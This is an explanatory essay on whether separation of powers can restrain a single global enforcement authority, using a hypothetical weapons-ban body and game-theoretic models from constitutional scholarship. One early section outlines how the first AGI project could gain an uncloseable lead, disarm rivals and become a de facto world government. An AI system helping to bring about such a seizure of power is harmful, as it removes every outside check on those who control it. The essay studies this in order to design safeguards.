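# Separation of powers inside a single global enforcement authority

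## What is a single stabilizing authority, and which of its powers could be separated?

A single stabilizing authority is one body able to enforce its rules everywhere on Earth, with no outside power able to stop it. Some writers on advanced technology see such a body as a way to keep the world stable once weapons become too dangerous to leave to rival states. To limit the danger from the authority itself, they may propose a narrow mandate, which permits it to perform only a short list of tasks. Because no outside power could enforce that mandate, the restraint would have to come from within the authority. States have long used the separation of powers for this purpose, giving rule-making, enforcement and adjudication to different bodies. It is an open question whether this separation still works when no power exists outside the government.

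The nearest established concept is the "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition is broad enough to cover a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine, but it would not cover a world government on Earth if independent space colonies lay within reach.

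Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic". Its inhabitants could pursue all sorts of goals, as people do in a liberal democracy, and their elected representatives could decide its policy. It could also confine itself to enforcing a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it from day to day. An authority with a narrow mandate would be a singleton of this minimal sort, permitted to use its almost unlimited power for only a few purposes.

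However, variety among the people who live under an authority does not mean that the power to decide is divided. A world republic with a parliament and a supreme court would still be a singleton, because its organs together produce one final decision. But the power to prevent internal threats poses a problem for any such republic, because someone inside it has to decide what counts as a threat, and the official who commands the force may be tempted to treat an inconvenient court order as one.

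### How one might arise

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes one route to a single global authority. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do the intellectual work that people do, must choose what rules its AGI will follow. By default, the project's governing board has the final say, including on changes to those rules. If AGI then leads quickly to far more capable systems, the board could gain a lead that no rival can close. It might disarm other militaries without bloodshed and block competing projects, becoming a world government in practice even though nobody had founded one. MacAskill and Hadshar think this depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is. It also depends on who runs the project. If a company runs it, the company's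 government can monitor and seize it. If a government runs it, no higher authority can do so, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. A consortium of governments would leave fewer strong rivals to make such threats.

They nonetheless count the scenario as a reason to prefer a consortium, because its members could oppose one another's ambitions. A footnote to the version posted as *Thoughts on AGI and World Government* illustrates this with what it describes as a very simplified model. Suppose that the leader of a democratic country has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and that *n* leaders would have to agree to do it. The chance of autocracy is then 0.2 to the power *n*, which for four countries is 0.16 per cent. This calculation is valid only if each leader's wish for autocracy is independent of the others'. If one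 leader wanting autocracy gave each of the other three a 50 per cent chance of wanting it too, the figure would be 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5 per cent, more than fifteen times as high. Similarly, adding branches inside an authority helps only to the extent that they do not fail together.

### The three functions in a small mandate

The usual list of functions comes from Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). The legislative power enacts, amends and repeals laws. The executive power makes peace or war, exchanges embassies, keeps public security and guards against invasion. The judicial power punishes criminals and settles disputes between individuals. Much of the executive's work concerns foreign powers, and in a world with one authority that part mostly disappears, leaving the executive to keep public security on a global scale.

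To illustrate how the three functions might look in a single authority, suppose it may only detect and stop the building of one banned class of weapon. In *rosehadshar's Shortform*, notes on how checks and balances might carry over into an era of advanced AI, Hadshar lists a similar arrangement among possible enforcement mechanisms: mass surveillance combined with drones that stop people building weapons of mass destruction.

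Even this mandate contains rule-making, enforcement and adjudication. Much of the equipment for making a weapon may also have legitimate uses, so someone has to decide how much is allowed. In the example, an assembly sets limits on the number of machines of a given type at one site and the kilograms of a given material. An operations arm inspects sites and disables whatever exceeds the limits. A tribunal hears challenges from people who say the inspectors miscounted or disabled something lawful. People could staff all three branches, or separately built AI systems could do part of the work.

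Suppose that one body does all three jobs. The threshold is 500 machines, and inspectors find a vaccine plant with 450. The body wants the plant shut, perhaps from honest suspicion and perhaps because the owner has been criticizing it. Its powers allow it to lower the threshold to 400, disable the plant, and then hear the owner's complaint and dismiss it on evidence that nobody else has seen, all within a day.

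Joining even two of the functions would do harm. Montesquieu feared that a ruler who both made and executed the laws would make tyrannical laws and execute them tyrannically. In the example, such a ruler could move the threshold to catch whichever owner it wanted to target. If the rule-makers were also the judges, they could decide at a hearing that the published threshold meant something else, even though the owner had obeyed it. If the inspectors were the judges, those who had miscounted the machines would rule on whether their own count was correct.

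Montesquieu's own argument for separating powers was thin. In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) found mostly tautologies in the famous passages, in which uniting the powers is bad because it unites them. He found a stronger argument in John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Legislators who must live under their own laws have a reason to avoid oppressive ones, but they lose that reason once they also control enforcement, because they can then exempt themselves and their friends. This matters for a weapons ban because the most likely place for a banned weapon to survive would be the authority's own laboratories, and an authority that sent out its own inspectors could choose never to send them there.

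Waldron's own defence of separation is that power should be used in a set order. A general rule should come before any action against a particular person, and a hearing should establish that the rule covers that person's conduct before force is used. One body could in principle keep to this order. Waldron gives the example of the Diplock courts, which sat without juries in Northern Ireland during the Troubles. A judge there would give himself the directions he would have given a jury, then find the facts, then pass sentence. Waldron concludes that separating the functions in thought has some value but is not enough, because a ruler with undivided power easily goes back to treating it as one thing. His argument needs some adjustment for a weapons ban, because the weapon could be built before a hearing is held.

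The greatest danger in the one-body version is that the body could expand its own mandate. *Montesquieu's Day in Court* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes from the legal scholar Laurence Claus a test under which a division of powers fails if any actor can conclusively determine the reach of its own powers. A body that both writes the thresholds and hears the challenges can do this. It could decide one year that fast computers are components of the banned weapon, and the next year that encrypted messages are, because weapon-builders use them. After some years of such decisions, the body would be governing the world under a mandate that was still narrow as written.

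### Strict separation, and checks

"Separation of powers" can refer to two arrangements. In the strict version, which Waldron quotes from the constitutional historian M.J.C. Vile, each branch keeps to its own function and does not encroach on the others, and nobody belongs to more than one branch. Under checks and balances, each branch also has some power to block or correct the others, which means taking a limited part in their work. In the weapons-ban authority, strict separation would only keep inspectors off the tribunal and judges out of the assembly. Checks would let the tribunal order the operations arm out of a factory, or let the assembly dismiss the arm's commander.

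The United States has the mixed kind. As the chapter *The Classic Concept* explains, the president can veto bills, though two thirds of each house can override a veto. Congress can impeach the president, and the Senate must consent to treaties and to the appointment of Supreme Court judges. Opponents of the draft constitution said this blending violated Montesquieu's principle. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), James Madison agreed with them that the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but denied that the draft came anywhere near it. Montesquieu had taken Britain as his model of liberty, and there the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, while the House of Lords heard final appeals. Madison argued that Montesquieu could therefore only have meant that those who hold the *whole* power of one department must not also hold the whole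 power of another. Madison also found that none of the American state constitutions had kept the departments entirely separate, although several emphatically declared that they must be.

In his next essay, *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison made the stronger claim that separation without mutual control does not last. Most of the states had relied on "parchment barriers", written limits with no means of enforcing them, and he described what followed in two of them. Virginia's constitution declared the three departments separate, but its judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs, so they were in no position to object when legislators decided matters that belonged in court. Madison took this account from Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who remarked that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". In Pennsylvania,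 a council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to review whether the branches had kept to the constitution. It found that the legislature had skipped the required public printing of bills, violated the right to jury trial, varied judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed, and taken over cases that belonged to the courts.

Madison chose these two cases as an advocate in the middle of a ratification campaign, and he conceded that the war explained some of the Pennsylvania breaches. They do support his modest conclusion that marking the limits on parchment is not a sufficient guard. His view of which branch is most dangerous is harder to apply to a global enforcement authority. He thought it was the legislature in a representative republic, because it controlled the other branches' pay and its powers were the hardest to define. The executive's powers were narrower and simpler,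 so he expected any usurpation by it to be obvious at once. Usurpation by an operations arm that inspects secret sites with secret instruments might be hard to detect, and that arm would also hold the force. Madison himself thought the danger lay in the executive where a hereditary monarch held extensive prerogatives. The Virginia case is still a reason to examine which branch the others depend on for their money, information or safety.

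### What ordinary constitutions have outside them

Pennsylvania's legislators had a duty to print bills so that the people could consider them. The rule did little to restrain the legislature, but it shows that the people were supposed to do the restraining. Madison likewise addressed his essays to the people of New York and told them to direct all their jealousy at the legislature. *Montesquieu's Day in Court* stresses that Montesquieu's balance relied on social classes, with nobles and commoners sitting in separate chambers and each able to stop the other, while his judges had almost no power. In each case, the branch that resisted had the support of a group outside the government.

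States also have neighbours, and Bostrom lists what can happen to a country that stagnates or adopts a ruinous system: competitors overtake it, other states invade or intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and the example of better-run societies encourages reform or revolt. He warns that none of these would operate in a bad singleton. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), argued that totalitarian states last only if they produce loyal successors, but as long as freer states exist, they must either expose those successors to demoralizing foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not face that dilemma. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". However, he guessed in a post on The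 Volokh Conspiracy that even if a world government came into being, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent.

A narrow mandate might leave some of these outsiders in place. Under the weapons-ban authority, countries could still hold elections and people could still move between countries. Bostrom allows that a good singleton might deliberately preserve such variety. But someone who moved from Brazil to Japan would still be within the inspectors' reach, and a national election could not recall the inspectors. National governments might still choose the members of the assembly, supply the staff or publish what they knew, which would give them influence for as long as the authority honoured the arrangement. If it stopped, they would have no force to use against it.

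Suppose the tribunal rules for the owner of the vaccine plant, but the operations arm shuts the plant anyway. Judges in an ordinary state could hope for help from newspapers, voters and provincial governments, and as a last resort from neighbouring countries. The tribunal may have only the assembly to turn to. The assembly's support would depend on what its members stand to gain or lose. Madison turned to such incentives next, in Federalist 51.

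## Why would one branch resist another?

Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), gave the classic answer: officials will defend their branch if they have the power to do so and something of their own to lose. He had found that written limits do not hold by themselves, so he looked for an "interior structure" of government whose parts would keep one another in place. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to Madison.)

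Madison argued that each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Taken strictly, this would mean that the people chose the president, the legislators and the judges through entirely separate channels. Madison made an exception for judges. Few people are qualified, he reasoned, so the method of choosing judges should aim at finding those few, and judges who hold office permanently soon stop feeling that they owe anything to whoever appointed them. He also argued that a president or judge who relied on the legislature for a salary would be independent in name only.

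These two rules shield officials from pressure but give them no reason to fight. So Madison wanted each official to have both the "constitutional means" and the "personal motives" to resist, in proportion to the danger of attack. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's powers ends up with a smaller job, so a senator who cares about the job will object.

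Madison admitted that the departments could not all defend themselves equally well. He would split the strongest, the legislature, into two chambers with different modes of election. The weaker executive needed strengthening, but he doubted that an absolute veto would do, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested instead linking the executive to the weaker chamber of the legislature, so that this chamber could support the executive without abandoning its own department. In the weapons-ban authority, the same remedy would split the operations arm and give the tribunal an ally inside it, perhaps the lawyers who approve each raid.

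Madison called all of these "auxiliary precautions". The primary control was the government's dependence on the people, and the state governments provided a second security from outside. He also considered a power independent of society that would protect the weak from the strong, which is closer to a single stabilizing authority. He wrote that hereditary and self-appointed rulers offer this protection, but that it is precarious because such a power may side with the strong or turn against everyone. He preferred a large republic with so many interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. A world assembly would contain more interests than any legislature in history, but that variety would restrain the enforcement authority only if it depended on the assembly for something.

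### One ruler and two groups

Economists and political scientists have since asked a more general version of Madison's question: why would anyone with power obey a constitution? *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) starts from the lack of an enforcer. A court can make a builder pay a homeowner he cheated because the government enforces the court's rulings, but nobody enforces a contract between the government and its citizens. Business partners without a court can at least stop dealing with a cheat, but most citizens cannot easily leave their country. That leaves joint resistance. A ruler can crush one group that rises alone, so no group rises unless it expects enough others to do the same.

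The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled this as a coordination problem. In the simplest version a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and needs the support of at least one of them to stay in power. The numbers here are illustrative. Each group starts with 8, and holding office is worth 4 to the ruler. Preying on a group moves 3 from that group to the ruler. Resisting costs a group 1, whether or not it succeeds. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and takes nothing. If only one resists, the ruler survives and keeps the 3. When the ruler preys on group A, the payoffs are these:

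| What the groups do | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Only A resists | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Only B resists | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the groups face this situation only once, B does better by staying out, whatever A does. A can predict this, so it gives way too, getting 5 instead of the 4 it would get by resisting alone. Both giving way is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither group would gain by changing its own. The ruler then gets 7, compared with 4 for preying on nobody.

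Preying on both groups at once is riskier for the ruler. Each group would have 5 if neither resisted, 7 if both did, and 4 if it resisted alone. There are now two equilibria, one in which both groups give way and one in which both resist, and each group's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A ruler who fears that both will resist will prey on one group at a time.

Group B has a reason to help A if the game repeats every year. Suppose the groups agree to resist whenever the ruler preys on either of them. If either ever fails to resist, the agreement collapses and the ruler preys on both from then on. B loses 1 this year by joining A, but would lose 3 in every later year by staying out. B will join as long as it values each year at least a quarter as much as the year before. The ruler expects both to resist, so it leaves both alone. But the repeated game also has a bad equilibrium,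 in which the ruler preys on A every year, everyone expects B to be safe for good, and B gains nothing by helping.

The two groups also need to agree on what counts as predation. If A regards a new tax as robbery and B regards it as routine, neither can count on the other. A publicly agreed limit gives both groups the same signal. More generally, Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that when no central enforcer exists, people who punish together need a shared standard for what deserves punishment. The standard works only if it is clear, stable and open. Such agreement is hard to reach in quiet times, and Weingast notes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) that constitutions often form out of crises.

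One of his cases is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s the Crown moved against the Whigs, with Tory support. James II then turned on the Tories' strongholds, the Church of England and local office, and leading men of both parties combined against him. Parliament afterwards wrote a list of things a king may not do. The case fits the game well, except that the two groups had invited William of Orange, who landed with a Dutch army, whereas opponents of a global authority would have no outside power to call on.

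An agreed limit can also fail, as Magna Carta did at first. King John disregarded the charter of 1215 within 90 days, and civil war followed, but the reissued version of 1225 lasted. Leeson and Suarez conclude that only the later charter met all three of their conditions for self-enforcement: clear and public limits, benefits for both ruler and citizens, and benefits for every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. The ruler must benefit because he will break the terms at the first chance if they are so harsh that he would rather risk a war. The third condition means that groups whose help nobody needs in a rebellion may get no protection from this kind of constitution. Leeson and Suarez illustrate this with another of John's charters, which confirmed the liberties of England's small Jewish community in 1201. Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290.

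### The early United States

Democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years, according to *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012). *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) develops a theory in which three conditions make such constitutions more likely to survive.

The limit condition is that the constitution must lower the stakes of holding power. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains that people who see the government as a threat to their property or safety will often support action outside the constitution to stop it. If the constitution keeps property and safety out of the government's reach, a group can lose an election without fearing for either. The consensus condition is that citizens must share a view of the limits and be ready to act on it together.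 Chicago Policy Review's *The Institutional Design of Sustainable Democracy* (2015) describes this consensus as a decentralized coordinating mechanism, the role the agreed limit plays for groups A and B. The adaptation condition is that the rules must allow change as circumstances change, since a bargain that suited everyone at the founding may stop suiting some of them.

The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, failed to adapt. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how Congress relied on the states for money and could not make them pay. Any amendment needed the approval of every state legislature, and when Congress asked for the power to levy a 5 per cent duty on imports, Rhode Island effectively blocked the proposal. The Constitution of 1787 let the national government act directly on citizens and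 required only three quarters of the states to approve an amendment. It was also a mutual security pact that sharply limited the states' ability to threaten one another.

The consensus condition was tested in the 1790s, when the governing Federalist party used its power against its opponents. In a passage quoted at Econlib, Weingast writes that both Madison and Thomas Jefferson thought the Constitution had failed. But enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson that their own party's conduct was illegitimate, and they helped vote President John Adams out in 1800. Those voters behaved like group B in the game, giving up an advantage to help the group under attack.

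Mittal and Weingast judge that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. Crises over slavery repeatedly threatened the nation until the Civil War removed the issue, after which, according to *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, self-enforcing democracy re-emerged for white men. Slavery is a large exception, since the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. The bargain gave enslaved Americans little more protection than Magna Carta gave England's Jews. The evidence also comes from a single country, studied by people who knew the outcome. Still, it shows members of a favoured group changing sides over a breach of the limits. The theory requires this, and a sceptic might doubt that it ever happens. However, they changed sides by voting, which would not be possible under a global authority without voters.

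### Do officials care how powerful their branch is?

The Federalist voters could imagine themselves as the next victims, but it is less obvious what an individual legislator loses when the legislature loses power. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson raised this objection to the idea of "empire-building government", which assumes that officials try to enlarge the institutions they serve in. Officials want re-election, money, a better job or a particular policy, and a stronger institution seldom brings them any of these. A member of Congress who spends a year defending its war powers does all of that work for a tiny share of the benefit, which is spread across 535 members, while voters at home may care more about a hospital. A member of the president's own party may not want to defend those powers at all.

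Public declarations of loyalty to a branch do little to rebut Levinson. In 2016 Paul Ryan, then the Republican Speaker of the House, hailed a court defeat for Barack Obama's immigration programme as a victory for the separation of powers. But Ryan also led the opposing party in the House, disliked the policy and had career interests, and any of these could explain the statement.

Better evidence comes from officials who put their institution ahead of party and ideology. In March 2004 two senior White House officials visited Attorney General John Ashcroft in intensive care and asked him to reauthorize a domestic surveillance programme. Ashcroft, a conservative Republican serving a Republican president, refused because he thought the programme legally flawed. In 2011 two of Obama's appointees, the top lawyer at the Defense Department and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of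 Legal Counsel, disputed his view that he could continue air strikes in Libya without Congress's authorization, but he continued them anyway. Chief Justice John Roberts upheld Obama's health-care law in 2012, reportedly after changing his vote, and concern for the Supreme Court's reputation is a plausible reason for the change.

In 1946 the US Congress cut the number of standing committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate so that it could better oversee a growing executive. Many members lost a committee post and gained no obvious party advantage. The political scientist Eric Schickler studied 42 institutional reforms in Congress between 1889 and 1990 and found that concern for the strength of Congress or of one chamber partly motivated at least nine of them.

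Nine in 42 is a modest share, and the individual cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Ashcroft and the Libya lawyers were also resisting a president from inside his own branch, so their loyalty was to a department or a professional standard. Still, the cases show that institutional loyalty exists and that it appears more often in executives and courts than in legislatures. Such loyalty can also lead executive officials to claim more power. Dick Cheney was deeply loyal to the presidency, and as vice-president he claimed powers for it that a friendly Congress would probably have granted on request. In a global enforcement authority, a half-hearted assembly would find it hard to restrain an operations arm full of equally loyal officials.

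### Making officials loyal to a branch

Institutional loyalty depends partly on design, including rules about who enters the institution. German judges join the judiciary early, give up the chance of a lucrative private practice, and are promoted based on other judges' assessments. The legal scholar John Langbein credits this career path with attracting very able people and tying their advancement to deciding cases well. The weapons-ban authority's tribunal could recruit and promote judges this way without an electorate, provided the operations arm had no say in promotions.

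Where officials can go after they leave also affects how willing they are to resist another branch. American federal judges have life tenure and salaries that Congress cannot cut, and in exchange many give up a great deal of money. John Roberts was earning more than a million dollars a year when he accepted a judgeship at about a sixth of that. The State Department's international lawyers tend to stay because their skills have little market elsewhere. By contrast, a tribunal judge who hoped to retire into a well-paid post with the operations arm would have a reason to please it. A ban on such moves would help, but the arm would be tempted to break it, so the assembly would need to see the arm's payroll.

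Officials also identify more readily with an institution that has one clear purpose, such as an office that only issues driving licences. The American drug regulator must be both cautious and quick, and its staff can disagree about which matters more. In a global enforcement authority, a narrow mandate would first strengthen the inspectorate, the branch that the others need to be able to resist, because inspectors whose only task is to stop a catastrophic weapon will find it easy to believe in their work. The tribunal would need an equally plain purpose, such as keeping lawful factories open. The assembly would probably inspire the least loyalty, because it has to accommodate the world's political disagreements.

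Finally, officials are influenced by the people they work and socialize with. John Marshall, an early chief justice, had his colleagues live together in a boarding house so that the Court would speak with one voice. The Constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, which keeps the two groups apart. A global tribunal could copy both arrangements. But the modern Supreme Court also draws support and criticism from many lawyers, scholars and journalists in Washington. A tribunal would have a similar circle around it only if it published its cases and its critics had nothing to fear from the inspectors.

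### Resistance without voters

A loyal tribunal may still lack the means to resist. In Weingast's game, each of the two groups matters because the ruler needs the support of at least one of them to stay in power. The commander of the operations arm might manage without the support of the tribunal or the assembly, but does need people to fly the drones and read the sensors.

*The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models a ruler who depends on administrators to carry out policy. The ruler chooses a policy, which may be legal or illegal, and the administrators choose how hard to work at it. Administrators who carry out an illegal order could be punished later if the ruler loses power. The harder they all work, the longer the ruler is likely to last and the smaller each administrator's risk. Each will therefore work hard if they expect the others to, and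 make little effort if they don't.

In the worked example, the legal limit is 1.8 and the ruler prefers a policy of 3. The ruler's score is the administrators' effort minus the distance between the chosen policy and 3. A legal policy of 1.8 gets full effort of 2, so the score is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. If the ruler orders the illegal policy of 3, the distance is zero and the score equals the effort. When the administrators hold back, that is only 0.592, so the ruler obeys the law. When they carry out the order zealously, it is 1.876, so the ruler breaks the law. The penalties are the same in both cases, and the outcome differs only because the administrators expect different things of one another. This is why a widely known rule can restrain a ruler even when its sanctions are weak.

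Some chance of punishment is still necessary. Administrators work up to the point where

P′(e) = T(e) K′(e),

where P′(e) is what a little more effort is worth to them, T(e) is the chance of later punishment, and K′(e) is how much the extra effort adds to the penalty. If the ruler can never fall and nobody else can punish them, T is zero, and they work exactly as hard on an illegal order as on a legal one. Dragu and Polborn assume that every ruler loses power eventually, and they point to what happened afterwards in several countries. Greece began prosecuting soldiers and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974. Courts in Argentina and Chile convicted hundreds of officials more than twenty years after military rule. Foreign courts have tried others. Under a permanent global authority there would be no foreign courts and perhaps no change of regime.

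A permanent authority could still have commanders who serve fixed terms. *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) argues that officials have a reason to refuse unlawful orders when they expect a law-abiding successor government not to enforce its predecessor's unlawful acts. Fixed terms could create a similar expectation inside the authority, as long as the outgoing commander did not choose the next one and could not destroy the records. Replacing the staff with obedient machines would remove this check. Whether an AI system could have anything like the ambition Madison described is a separate question.

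Member governments could also take the role of the two groups. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) ask what prevents a central government from overwhelming its member units, and what prevents the units from shirking their share of the work. Suppose that two blocs of countries each supply half of the inspectors, and that the operations arm cannot cover the world with half. If the arm starts closing lawful plants in bloc A, bloc A can withdraw its inspectors, and bloc B can help by withdrawing its own. The tribunal would not need force, because its ruling would give both blocs the same public signal that the arm had exceeded its authority.

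The blocs would want to resist selectively, since they still need protection from the banned weapon. The economist Erturk describes elites who do this by acting together. They comply when a ruler's threats serve their common interest and refuse when they don't. But withdrawing inspectors would leave part of the world unwatched for a time, so the blocs would lose more by resisting. If that loss rose from 1 to 2 in the game above, bloc B would join in resisting only if it valued each year at least two fifths as much as the year before, up from a quarter. The commander could produce the same effect while giving up less by taking 3 from bloc A and handing 1 of it to bloc B.

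## When do branches collude instead of checking each other?

A commander who shares the takings with bloc B is buying off a group that should have resisted. Branches of one government can make the same bargain. The assembly and the operations arm each overlook what the other takes, and the people who pay for both lose. Economists have modelled when officials gain more from this kind of bargain than from opposing each other.

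### Opposed interests and joint consent

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, treat a constitution as an incomplete contract. It settles who decides but leaves open much of what they will decide, so officials can use their power to take benefits for themselves, which economists call "rents". Voters can remove officials who take too much, but this threat alone is not enough. Separating the executive from the legislature gives voters further protection, as long as the two bodies have opposed interests and policy requires the agreement of both. In one version of the model, the president sets the tax rate and the legislature decides the spending.

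A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a government can collect at most 100 a year and its real work costs 40. Officials can pocket any of the money, but voters dismiss anyone who takes more than a set amount. Officials value money four fifths as much for each year they have to wait for it, so taking *r* every year, starting now, is worth 5*r* to them today.

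A single ruler can take all 100 in the treasury and lose office, or take *r* every year and stay. Staying is better for the ruler only if 5*r* is at least 100, so voters have to tolerate rents of 20 a year. If they set a lower limit, the ruler would take everything and leave.

Now suppose there are two officials, and each can draw on the treasury without the other's signature. If one takes only *r*, the other could take the remaining 100 − *r*. Each holds back only if 5*r* is at least 100 − *r*, so voters must allow each official about 16.7 a year. That totals about 33, compared with 20 for the single ruler. Separation makes voters worse off here because they must pay two people not to empty the same treasury. *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), an earlier version of the paper, warned that a badly designed separation can create such a "common pool" problem.

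Joint consent changes the result when one official sets the tax but has no say in the spending, and another spends the money but cannot raise any. The tax-setter gains nothing from a high tax, because the spender would keep the surplus and voters would dismiss the tax-setter. So the tax-setter collects only the necessary 40 plus the spender's *r*. The spender can take all of that and lose office, or take *r* every year. For the spender to choose *r* every year, 5*r* has to be at least 40 + *r*, so *r* is 10, half of what the single ruler takes.

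However, this result assumes that the two officials cannot make a deal. Suppose the spender promises the tax-setter 40 in return for a tax of 100. The spender keeps 60, more than the 50 that ten a year is worth. The tax-setter gets 40, which may well be worth more than the job's salary. If so, both gain, provided the tax-setter trusts the spender to pay once the money comes in.

Voters would at least dismiss the pair afterwards. In a global authority without voters, the assembly and the operations arm could repeat the deal every year. The assembly might still have a reason to keep the levy low if the countries that pay it chose the assembly's members and could recall them. Persson and colleagues similarly recommend that voters set the two bodies against each other by aligning the weaker body's interests with their own.

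### Why checks can make officials cheaper to bribe

So far the officials have only had each other to bargain with. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, add a wealthy outsider. Their society has a poor majority and a rich minority, which makes up a share δ of the population. The government's spending has to satisfy the budget constraint

(1 − δ)Tᵖ + δTʳ + Rᴸ + Rᴾ ≤ τȳ.

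Here Tᵖ and Tʳ are the payments to each poor and each rich person, Rᴸ and Rᴾ are the rents of the legislator and the president, τ is the tax rate, and ȳ is average income. Every unit a politician pockets is therefore one the government cannot pay to citizens.

The president decides everything when there are no checks. Checks let the legislator reallocate the rents, though the president still sets the tax and the payments. The legislator would take all the rents, so the president leaves none and pays the whole revenue to the poor. The president comes from the poor majority and cares about its income as well as money. With probability *q*, the rich manage to organize and offer the president a bribe to redistribute less.

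Suppose that tax revenue is 50, that an unchecked president would keep 10 of it, and that the president's satisfaction from money rises with its square root. The model then divides the 50 as follows:

| Constitution | President | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Checks, no bribe | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Checks, with a bribe | 10 | 30 | 10 |

In the last row, the rich pay the president a bribe of 10 and get 20 that would have gone to the poor. The president accepts because someone with no rents values the first few units of money very highly. An unchecked president already has rents of 10, and values keeping one more unit no more than giving it to the poor. The rich do not try to bribe such a president, because they would have to pay more than 1 for every 1 they gained.

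Voters choose the constitution before they know whether the rich will organize. If they remove the checks, the poor get 40 for certain. If they keep them, the poor get either 50 or 30. They do better without checks when *q* is above one half. The general condition is

q > v′(R\*)R\* / v(R\*),

where R\* is what an unchecked president takes, v(R\*) is the satisfaction it brings and v′(R\*) is the extra satisfaction from one more unit. If the president cares much less about the poor, the rich can buy all of the redistribution, and the condition becomes q > R\*/τȳ. With the same rents and revenue, that would be 10/50, so the poor majority would drop the checks once the chance of bribery passed 20 per cent.

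Acemoglu and colleagues offer this as an explanation for Latin American referendums that strengthened presidents, though they acknowledge that the presidents never made the argument explicitly in their speeches. The explanation also requires a president who favours the majority, because the poor would never want to remove the checks if politicians cared only about money.

If honest judges can detect and stop a bribe with probability *s*, the chance of successful bribery falls from *q* to (1 − *s*)*q*. With *q* at 60 per cent and *s* at 40 per cent, the chance is 36 per cent, low enough that the voters in the table would keep their checks.

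Even judges who take bribes can help, because the rich then have to bribe two people. In the model, using the table's numbers, the rich would pay the president and the judge 2.5 each and take 10 from the poor, half of what they took before. But this works only if the judge also cares about the poor, because a judge from the rich minority would allow the bribe without being paid.

In the weapons-ban authority, the wealthy outsider might be a country that wants the inspectors to overlook its laboratories, or the operations arm itself, if it has secret funds. A tribunal with tight limits on its pay and privileges would have little to lose by taking a bribe. The usual remedy is to pay judges well, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that voters might prefer wealthy politicians for similar reasons. But a buyer with almost unlimited funds could offer a well-paid judge a larger bribe.

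### Parties that span the branches

Officials in different branches can also cooperate without a bribe because they belong to the same party. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1998) compared separated powers with the cohesive legislative majorities typical of parliamentary systems. In their model, cohesive majorities spread benefits more equally but bring more waste and higher taxes than separated powers do.

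Daryl Levinson had doubted that officials care much about the power of their own branch. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), he and another legal scholar, Richard Pildes, went further and argued that competition between parties provides most of the checks in the United States. A president's allies in Congress gain from the president's success, so they have little reason to resist. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, one party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

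Levinson and Pildes argued that the courts do not supply the missing check, because judges generally uphold what a president does if Congress has authorized it or silently gone along with it. In 2004 the Supreme Court accepted Congress's September 2001 authorization of military force as a sufficient basis for military detentions. Levinson and Pildes concluded that strong judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein admired the article but thought its thesis might be overstated in places. He pointed to Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried to defend Congress's powers under a Republican president, though without notable success.

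The best-known investigations of American presidents fit the argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings. Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president in each case. A Republican House impeached Bill Clinton in 1998, and a Democratic House impeached Donald Trump in 2019. But a list of famous confrontations leaves out the times when a divided government failed to check an abuse.

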